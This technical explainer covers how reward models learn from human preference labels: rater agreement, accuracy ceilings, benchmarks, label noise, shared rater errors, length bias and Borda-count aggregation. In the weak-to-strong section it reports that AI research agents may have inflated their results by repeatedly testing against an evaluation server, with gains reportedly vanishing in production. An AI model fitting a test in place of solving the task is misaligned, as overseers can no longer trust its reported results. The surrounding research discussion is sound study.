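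High agreement does not prove that raters are careful. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who supplied no training labels and did not have to pass the first group's screening test. Raters in this second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did.

### How often the model agrees with them

To test whether a reward model can predict the choices of raters it wasn't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups. They trained a model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the left-out group. (An appendix labels these two figures confusingly, but the main text is clear.) The small drop of about three points suggests that most of what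 the models learned was common to the whole pool. The left-out raters came from that same pool, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict a different population.

Accuracy on the summaries rose slowly with scale. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. If the gain from doubling the comparisons stayed the same, ten more points would take about nine doublings, or more than 30 million comparisons.

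The 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single person. Although it was trained only on Reddit posts, it also transferred to news articles, where it matched raters' choices between summaries 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% for raters matching each other.

A reward model can be about as accurate as people overall and still make different mistakes. In another test, the team had raters make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version. The model did 82.8% of the time and the people 84.1%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time and the people 76.4%. The model had learned too strong a preference for longer summaries.

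### The ceiling

A reward model with 72.4% accuracy may still have room to improve even if its raters agree with each other only 72.6% of the time, because a model can match individual raters more often than they match each other. It can do this by always giving the more popular answer. It then disagrees with a rater only when that rater holds the less popular view, whereas two raters can disagree because either of them does.

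Let m be the share of raters who choose the more popular response in a pair, so that m is at least 0.5. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one:

agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

The best possible predictor always picks the response that most raters prefer. If a fraction m of raters prefer that response, the predictor matches a randomly chosen rater with probability m. Its accuracy over a dataset is the average of m across all pairs. The agreement rate between raters alone doesn't determine this average, because different mixtures of easy and contested pairs can have the same agreement rate but different averages of m.

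The lowest ceiling comes from a dataset in which raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others. If u is the share of unanimous pairs, then

u + (1 − u)/2 = 0.726, so u = 0.452

The predictor gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the rest, so the ceiling is 0.452 + 0.548/2 = 0.726, which in this case equals the agreement rate.

The highest ceiling comes from a dataset in which every pair is equally contested. Then

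m² + (1 − m)² = 0.726, so m = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1))/2 = 0.836

On every pair, about 84 in 100 raters prefer the same response, so a predictor that always picks that response is right 83.6% of the time.

All other mixtures fall between these two. For example, if raters are unanimous on 30% of pairs and split 73 to 27 on the rest, they still agree about 72.6% of the time, and the ceiling is about 81%. The lower bound holds because the majority share m on a pair is never smaller than the agreement rate, m² + (1 − m)². The upper bound holds because m grows more and more slowly as agreement rises, so for a given average agreement, the average of m is highest when all pairs are alike.

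InstructGPT's reward models could therefore have been at their maximum possible accuracy or 11 points below it. Matching the rate at which people agree with each other does not show that a model has reached that maximum.

One result from the summarization project suggests that its ceiling was well above the agreement rate. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters on pairs that several people had labelled, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, polling three people would not have helped, because the majority would still be equally likely to go either way. If every pair had been equally contested, the formula gives m = 0.83. The majority of three would then be the popular choice 92% of the time, and would match a researcher about 78% of the time if researchers choose as raters do. The observed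 77% is much closer to this second case.

The calculation assumes that the model's input doesn't identify the rater. If it did, the model could predict some of the unpopular choices too, and its maximum accuracy would be higher. The agreement rate and the model's accuracy also need to be measured on similar pairs, because some comparisons are much harder than others. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

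### Agreeing with a rater or with a checked answer

Most published comparisons of reward models use shared benchmarks rather than held-out labels from each model's own raters. Some benchmarks count a model's choice as correct if it matches a person's choice, and others if the chosen answer passes a check.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one benchmark of each kind, released together as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The human preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared answers from two unnamed language models. Accuracy on this part excludes ties. The correctness part uses questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Four language models answered each selected question 32 times, and the answers were marked using the tests'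 own methods. The reward model must score a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same language model.

The best possible score on the correctness part is 100%. On the human preference part it is unknown, because only one visitor voted on each pair, so nobody can calculate how often two visitors would agree. An accuracy of 70% on that part could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

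A reward model that copies its raters' errors of judgement loses no points on the human preference part if the visitors make the same errors, but it does lose points on the correctness part. Frick and colleagues assume that expert raters would always prefer correct answers, but not all raters are experts.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used checked answers in *RewardBench 2* because they considered human preferences too subjective a target. The benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

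The benchmark also has a section called Ties, for questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another. Ordinary accuracy can't test this, because it requires a single right choice.

*RewardBench 2* checks responses in several ways, some more certain than others. Programs verify whether a response obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. The researchers inspected every mathematics problem by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response independently, and the researchers kept it only if the models agreed, then spot-checked examples. A high score on factual questions therefore partly measures agreement with other AI systems.

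Researchers were still using these tests in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which studies language models as judges, uses RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect small errors and ignore style, and both versions of RewardBench. The paper leaves out Ties because its judges must choose a single best response.

The next table compares two open reward models, using results collected in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The first, from the same paper, has 8 billion parameters. The second, INF-ORM, has 70 billion and had the best average among the earlier open reward models in the paper's comparison. RMB is a benchmark of everyday requests whose labels come mainly from GPT-4, with some human verification.

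| Benchmark | What makes a choice right | Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | INF-ORM (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference | a visitor's vote | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| RMB | mainly GPT-4's judgement | 81.2 | 70.5 |
| PPE correctness | a checked answer | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | a checked answer, by several methods | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench | curated labels, partly checked answers | 93.7 | 95.1 |

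INF-ORM has the top score on the original RewardBench, but other models beat it on every other test. Across 31 open models, Liu and colleagues found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with better results on newer tests. Of the 20 models with the best RewardBench scores, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The best Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1, averages 84.1 on RewardBench 2, but it scores 66.3 on precise instructions and 98.4 on spotting off-topic answers. Malik and colleagues found that a model's average score on RewardBench 2 predicted results well for best-of-n selection but poorly for training with PPO.

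The Skywork models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and Liu and colleagues attribute their results to better data. They trained the models on 26 million preference pairs. Human raters labelled a small part of these. The raters had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Language models labelled many more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. The larger Skywork models predict visitors' votes better than earlier models did, although most of their training labels did not come directly from people.

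### More data and larger models

If preference prediction improved steadily with scale, developers could reduce prediction error just by collecting more labels and training larger networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested this with about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated an answer with more net upvotes as preferred to one with fewer, and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then measured the loss on three kinds of test:

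- **Adversarial tests** pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains an error or misses the question. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Objective tests** have a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming. The smallest model did not improve on any of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some but got worse on harder ones. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
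- **Subjective tests** use the judgements of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained raters or GPT-4. The loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases rose. The largest model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Disagreement among raters could explain why the loss on subjective tests levelled off, but not why it rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training and test labels reflect different tastes. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length, correctly predicting 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data and larger networks, the models relied less on length and formatting, so they did worse on tests whose raters liked long, heavily formatted answers.

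To check this explanation, the team added length and formatting to the model's score as separate predictors and fitted their weights to each test. The 72-billion-parameter model then predicted Chatbot Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one. More training data still didn't help, and the team left open why. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since it can raise the loss even when accuracy doesn't fall.

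Accuracy on held-out votes from StackExchange itself kept improving with both data and model size, so the result does not mean that subjective preferences are impossible to learn with more data. The difficulty was in transferring what the models learned from one group of people to another, though some of it did transfer. In a smaller experiment with 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on votes from all of StackExchange.

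Further training on ordinary preference data narrowed the mismatch, but size still helped more on some tasks than on others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on the same set of about 800,000 preference pairs. After the correction for style, the larger model was 9 points more accurate on general-knowledge questions (79.3% versus 70.3%) and 6 points more accurate on difficult science questions (63.8% versus 57.6%). On votes from Chatbot Arena, it was only about 2 points more accurate (68.9% versus 66.8%). A second vote on each of those pairs would show how much of the remaining 31% any model could predict.

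## What happens to raters' errors, and can the copy judge better than the raters?

Raters' misclicks fall on good and bad responses alike, so they largely cancel out over many labels. But a misconception that most raters hold shifts the labels on every pair of a certain type in the same direction, and a well-fitted reward model reproduces it. The model can therefore judge better than its raters, but only if enough of their errors are independent of one another or if the base model already contains knowledge that the raters lack.

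### Random flips

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and that every label has the same chance ε of recording the opposite of what the rater meant. A label in favour of A then comes either from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and records it wrongly. The share of labels in favour of A is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

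If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true preference of 80% appears as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The gap between the two scores in a fitted Bradley–Terry model shrinks from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The scores keep their order, because flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, which is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Given enough labels, the flips therefore don't change which response best-of-n selection picks, since it depends only on the order of the scores, as Sun and colleagues stress.

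The flips still do some damage, because they compress wide gaps more than narrow ones. A 99% preference has a true gap of 4.60, which is 3.3 times the gap for an 80% preference. With 20% of labels flipped, the 99% preference appears as 79.4%, with a gap of 1.35. That is only 1.8 times the gap for the 80% preference, which the flips also shrink. Training under a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps, so the flips weaken the pressure on the policy to avoid terrible answers rather than merely poor ones.

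Flips also make labels less informative. When raters are nearly evenly split on a pair and a fraction ε of labels is flipped, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the preference as reliably as without flips. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

A developer who knows ε can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p. But developers can't infer ε from single labels, because a 68% share could come from an 80% preference with flips or from a 68% preference without any. Showing the same pair to the same rater twice would help distinguish these cases. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of random responses.

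All of this depends on the flips being unrelated to the content of the responses. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the shorter answer still gets 56% of them. If instead 20% of the labels come from raters who click on the longer answer without reading either, the shorter answer gets only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so most labels now favor the longer one.

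### Should developers discard doubtful labels?

Removing the labels most likely to be wrong didn't help when Stiennon and colleagues tried it. Their raters marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were in each choice between two summaries. For each rater, the team set a confidence threshold above which they expected the labels to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold improved the reward model less than those above it, but leaving them out made it less accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. This fits the formula, since even a label that is wrong 40% of the time is some evidence for the correct choice.

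Taking the majority vote of three raters gave better labels, but the team usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. A reward model can average out rater errors across similar pairs, just as it can across repeated votes on the same pair, and three different pairs also give it more varied examples than three votes on one.

Close calls may carry information that easy ones lack. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons from the same summarization project that more than one person had labelled. They trained four reward models on different sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture, and a random sample. On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the balanced mixture was the most accurate, and the one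 trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. Their explanation is that when raters all agree, the two summaries often differ superficially, so the model learns little about finer differences.

The choice of labels also seemed to change which aspects of quality the score reflected. The team compared each model's scores with experts' marks for summaries of news articles, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical. The high-agreement model's scores correlated best with factual consistency (0.75, against 0.35 for the balanced mixture), while the balanced mixture's correlated best with relevance (0.74, against 0.51). Chance may explain part of this difference, because the random sample also mixed easy and hard pairs, yet its correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, about twice that of the balanced mixture.

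### How averaging improves on a single rater

If eleven raters judge a pair independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right whenever at least six of them are. The probability of this is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(11−k) = 0.92

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of eleven. The same sum for three raters gives 78%, and with more and more raters the result approaches 100%. Averaging also works in reverse. If each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time.

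A reward model rarely gets eleven labels on one pair, but it gets single labels on many similar pairs, and fitting the weights averages over them. Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs in which one answer contains the right date and the other a wrong one, and raters independently choose the right date 70% of the time. The loss is lowest when the answer with the right date scores log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. The model then predicts a 70% chance that a rater will choose the right date, which matches the raters' actual rate. Because the answer with the right date scores higher in every pair, always choosing the higher-scoring answer gives the right date 100% of the time.

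The copy judges better than a single rater here because it learns the whole pool's tendency, so picking the answer it scores higher always matches the more common choice. This works only if the base model's features distinguish a right date from a wrong one. If they don't, the copy can't learn the raters' 70% preference for the right date, and it will score both answers about the same.

### Models of judges

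Psychologists found that a simple copy of an expert could outperform the expert decades before anyone trained a reward model on text. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' judgements of 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient, the psychologists saw scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, with a weight for each of the 11 scores. Like a reward model, each regression learned only from the judge's ratings, not from the patients' actual diagnoses.

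He then measured how well the ratings and the regressions' predictions correlated with the diagnoses.

| Who or what judged | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Model of a psychologist, least accurate | 0.16 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a psychologist, typical | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
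| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Model of a psychologist, most accurate | 0.43 |
| Best possible linear rule, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The typical model was slightly better than the typical psychologist, both overall and in five of the seven groups of patients. Models built on a small set of patients also did better than their psychologists on new patients. The gains were modest, though, and a model of a psychologist who judged poorly was still poor.

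Goldberg's explanation is that people have off days. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different occasions, while a regression always gives the same answer. An equation shows what the model gains and loses:

judge's accuracy = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

model's accuracy = G · R_e

R_e is the accuracy of the best linear rule, and R_s is how closely a linear model fits the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the judge's linear model and the best linear rule. C measures the judge's skill beyond a linear rule, such as noticing an informative combination of scores. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with their linear model adds about 0.07 to the correlation, because R_s drops out of the first term, and subtracts about 0.05, because the nonlinear skill is lost.

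If the model's advantage comes from removing random error, it should disappear when averaging has already removed most of that error. The advantage did disappear with the average of all 29 ratings, and the model of that average was slightly worse than the average itself.

Another possible explanation is that using a linear rule matters more than copying the judge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights were superior to real judges. The predictors in such studies are coded to rise or fall steadily with the outcome, so adding them up with the correct signs may be enough to predict well. Dawes's later review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also favours linear models over clinical intuition for predicting numerical outcomes from numerical predictors, including models whose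 weights come from simulating a judge.

If copies improve on their sources by removing noise, a reward model's advantage over its raters should depend mainly on the number of labels and how independent their errors are. If the improvement comes mostly from using good predictors, the advantage should depend mainly on the features the base model supplies.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

Experiments in which one language model labels data for a larger one test how much the base model contributes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy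 of the larger model on the correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70%, and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of zero.

In this set-up, the teacher's errors are systematic. A model that misreads a certain kind of sentence will tend to misread it every time, so more labels from the same teacher don't help. If the student does better, it must be because its pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task. The correct rule may then be easier for it to learn than the teacher's pattern of mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' terms, the teacher only needs to elicit an ability the student already has.

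The students consistently outperformed their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half the gap. Adding a term to the loss that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports its weakest results on reward modelling. In a test on OpenAI's own preference data for ChatGPT, a student at the level of GPT-3.5 was trained on the choices of a teacher at the level of GPT-2. The paper calls the recovery, meaning the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closed, "particularly poor". Two additional techniques brought it to between about 30% and 40%. One was to train the student on the text of the data, without labels, before showing it the teacher's choices. The ceiling was a reward model trained on the dataset's original labels,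 so even full recovery would only have produced an ordinary reward model, and would not have shown that a model can avoid the errors of human raters.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their set-up may be easier than supervision by people. First, the student's pretraining text contains human-level work on these tasks, but there may be no such examples for tasks beyond human ability. Second, the student may lack the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, while future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. The second difference probably matters for today's reward models too. Their base models were trained on a great deal of human opinion, including bad judgement, so the features needed to predict a rater's mistakes may be readily available.

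Later work has recovered more of the gap on preference data, but it isn't clear how far the improvement generalizes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned chat preferences from one with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving on the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents based on Claude then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the agents, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

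The agents could test their ideas repeatedly on an evaluation server, so some of the gain may have come from fitting that test. Anthropic itself says in its technical write-up that the field needs metrics that agents can improve on without overfitting. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results then "vanished in production". *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models trained by weaker reward models after a change in the preferences they have to predict, and its title also suggests that gains on familiar data may not carry over.

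### Errors that raters share

Averaging can't remove an error that most raters make. Suppose, as before, that each rater is right 70% of the time overall, but that a fifth of the pairs are misleading, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident. Raters are right on only 30% of these pairs and on 80% of the others. The table compares this case with one where errors are fully independent and one where all raters make the same mistakes.

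| Raters voting on each pair | Independent errors | A fifth of pairs mislead most raters | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% right | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 70% |

When some pairs mislead most raters, adding raters soon stops helping. Beyond a certain number, it makes the majority vote slightly less accurate, because the majority becomes increasingly likely to be wrong on those pairs. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal this problem. Two raters agree 58% of the time if their errors are independent, 66% if a fifth of the pairs are misleading, and 100% if their errors are identical. A developer who judged the labels by agreement alone would therefore rank the three cases in reverse order of quality.

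Goldberg's psychologists made many of the same errors. If their errors had been independent, averaging 29 ratings that each correlated 0.28 with the diagnosis would have produced a correlation of about 0.84, but the actual correlation was 0.35. They all saw only the same 11 scores, so a patient whose scores were misleading misled all of them. Raters who compare the same two answers without looking anything up can share errors for a similar reason.

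### Inconsistent raters who lean one way

Some of the best evidence on whether real raters' errors cancel out comes from asking people to judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgments in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

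In PRISM, one person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The PRISM team examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical response at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 concerned content, such as greetings, that nobody has much of a preference about. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way, as with a neutral reply to whether Kanye West is a good role model. It isn't clear how common such inconsistency is, because the paper's main text reports it for 20% of near-identical pairs and an appendix gives 55%.

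PluriHarms contains a few pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and they show both kinds of error. One pair asks how to find weaknesses in an app by taking its code apart. About 22% of raters gave the two prompts marks more than 30 points apart, but the average marks differed by only 1 point, so the inconsistencies cancelled out. Another pair asks how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. A similar share of raters, 24%, gave marks more than 30 points apart, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. The wording had moved raters in the same direction, so adding more raters would not have brought the two averages together. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the version with the higher mark mentions ignoring alarms, which some raters may have considered a real difference.

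Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters were more lenient. They compared how much each person's marks varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The half of raters who varied less within themes by this measure gave marks 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the measure's correlation with a person's average mark was −0.65. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulated panels of five, the verdict changes on 17 prompts when all five raters come from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they all come from the less consistent half.

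These results don't establish that the lenient raters are wrong. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will vary more within the theme than one who gives every such prompt a high mark, and so would score as less consistent on this measure. There is also no answer key for harm here that could settle which group judges better. But a developer can't treat inconsistency as neutral noise, because removing the less consistent raters makes the dataset stricter. It is an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, whether removing them would improve a reward model.

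Developers also could not easily screen out such raters in advance. In a statistical model covering 97 of the raters, age, sex, education, income, politics and several psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, and the topic of the prompts mattered more than who was rating them.

A shared error could also come from the conditions in which people work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer different responses, for instance ones that offer immediate emotional validation. The reward model would then learn an average over the states its raters were in:

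average preference = E over states s of σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) )

Suppose raters choose a soothing answer over a more measured one 40% of the time when calm and 80% of the time when under strain. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters, raters choose the soothing answer 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52% of the time overall, so the model scores it higher. Passing good and bad moods would average out, but a lasting shift would not, even if each rater's state were independent of everyone else's. Shared working conditions would also make raters' errors correlated. If the correlation between any two raters' errors on a pair were 0.1, 1,000 labels would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

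This is an untested hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets also rarely record working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements.

### Length, formatting and style

Raters often favour longer responses, and it can be hard to tell whether this is an error. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries of news articles out of seven, the article's first three sentences, used as a summary, averaged 6.23, while the summaries published with the articles averaged 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length accounts for most of the difference. But longer summaries also covered more of the article, and the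 researchers reviewed a sample of these judgements and found them reasonable.

A reward model can rely on such cues even more than its raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often reward models and people preferred a response that had been altered to be longer, more structured, vaguer, more agreeable to the user or fuller of jargon. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, substantial for length, and only about 15% for structure, such as lists and headings. Language models prompted to act as judges also departed from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness.

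A reward model can favor a cue more than its raters do, even if they don't care about the cue at all. Suppose raters always choose the answer that covers the question better, and in 80% of the training pairs that answer is also the longer one. A network that can measure length but not coverage fits the labels best by scoring the longer answer 1.39 higher, which corresponds to an 80% chance that raters will choose it. If an answer is then padded with empty sentences, raters see no improvement and may even prefer the original, but the model still predicts an 80% chance that they will choose the padded version. Because this is an error in predicting the raters, adding training comparisons in which the longer answer is worse would reduce it, unless raters themselves choose padded answers.

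The edited summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project fit this account. The reward model's bias toward length showed only when a person had improved a summary by shortening it. When the improvement made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the new version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time, so a test made up only of such edits would have missed the bias. Larger models weren't reliably less biased, either. The team also compared a Reddit post's title, used as its summary, with the same title written twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 58.4% of the time.

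## What does a reward model learn when raters disagree?

Two raters can choose different responses without either making a mistake, because one may want a short answer and the other a thorough one. A reward model gives each response a single score for everyone, so training has to combine these preferences. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data. The majority's favourite can therefore come second, and a strong preference counts no more than a weak one.

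### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the clearest example, because developers usually pool all raters' choices and give the model only the prompt and the responses. The raters' instructions can also be hidden context. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness.

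In the paper's model, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and a rater in context z always chooses the response with the higher utility. The labels reveal only an average over contexts:

p(a, b) = probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

Ties count as half. The definition also covers inconsistent raters, since z can include random noise in each utility. It is so broad that almost every preference dataset has some hidden context.

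### The Borda count

With only two responses, a Bradley–Terry model can exactly match how often raters choose each one. Three responses form three pairs, each with its own share of choices, but the model has only two independent score gaps, so it usually can't match all three shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average rate at which it beats the others.

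The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that every response can take any score at all. The proof starts from the slope of the loss with respect to one response's score, s_a. At the minimum this slope is zero:

Σ over c ≠ a of [ σ(s_a − s_c) − p(a, c) ] = 0

The predicted win rates of each response therefore add up to the same total as its actual win rates, even if the individual pairs don't match. Adding ½ to both totals, for a comparison of a with itself, gives

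f(s_a) = ½ + Σ over c ≠ a of p(a, c), where f(t) = Σ over all c of σ(t − s_c)

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher total of wins. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equality of predicted and actual wins back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

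Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters (60%) prefer A to either alternative, so A's average win rate is 0.6. Only 40% prefer B to A, but all raters prefer B to C, so B averages 0.7. C averages 0.2. If we set A's score to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.30 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Model's prediction |
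|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but most raters prefer A. If the developer removes C from the data, the order reverses and A scores 0.41 higher than B. Nobody ranks C first, yet its presence determines which of the other two a policy learns to give more often. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, A and B equally likely at the start, and C in the data, the ideal policy gives B about 21 times as often as A.

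This result isn't obviously unfair, because B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. They also report the classic criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The rule's dependence on which responses happen to be in the data is harder to defend. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem to responses drawn independently from any distribution, with the average win rate weighted by how often each opponent appears. In the example, B scores above A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Language models often change these proportions by writing one answer several times in slightly different words. If the raters' preferences stay the same but the data contain four near-copies of A, along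 with B and C, then C's share falls to a sixth and A comes first again.

Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer must then decide how to measure closeness. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also changes the rule. The new rule is Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win and puts A first in the example.

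### Strength of preference

Suppose 80% of raters value response X by 0.1 more than Y, and the other 20% value Y by 5 more than X. If everyone picks the response they prefer, X gets 80% of the labels, and the reward model scores X log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than Y. But Y's average utility is higher by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most customers, but it seriously harms the students who need the grant.

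The Borda count ignores how strongly raters prefer a response because it averages ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's count equals its percentile in each rater's own ordering of the responses, averaged over raters. A rater who slightly prefers the top response gives it the same percentile as one whose education depends on it. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which the paper notes can be good or bad.

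No other way of processing the same labels would solve the problem in general. In one population, half the raters might value Y 3 units more than X and half 1 unit less. In another, half might value Y 1 unit more than X and half 3 units less. Y has the higher average utility in the first population and the lower in the second. But the labels split 50 to 50 in both, so any fixed method must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

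Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's utility, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because income affects the value of one kind of answer far more than others.

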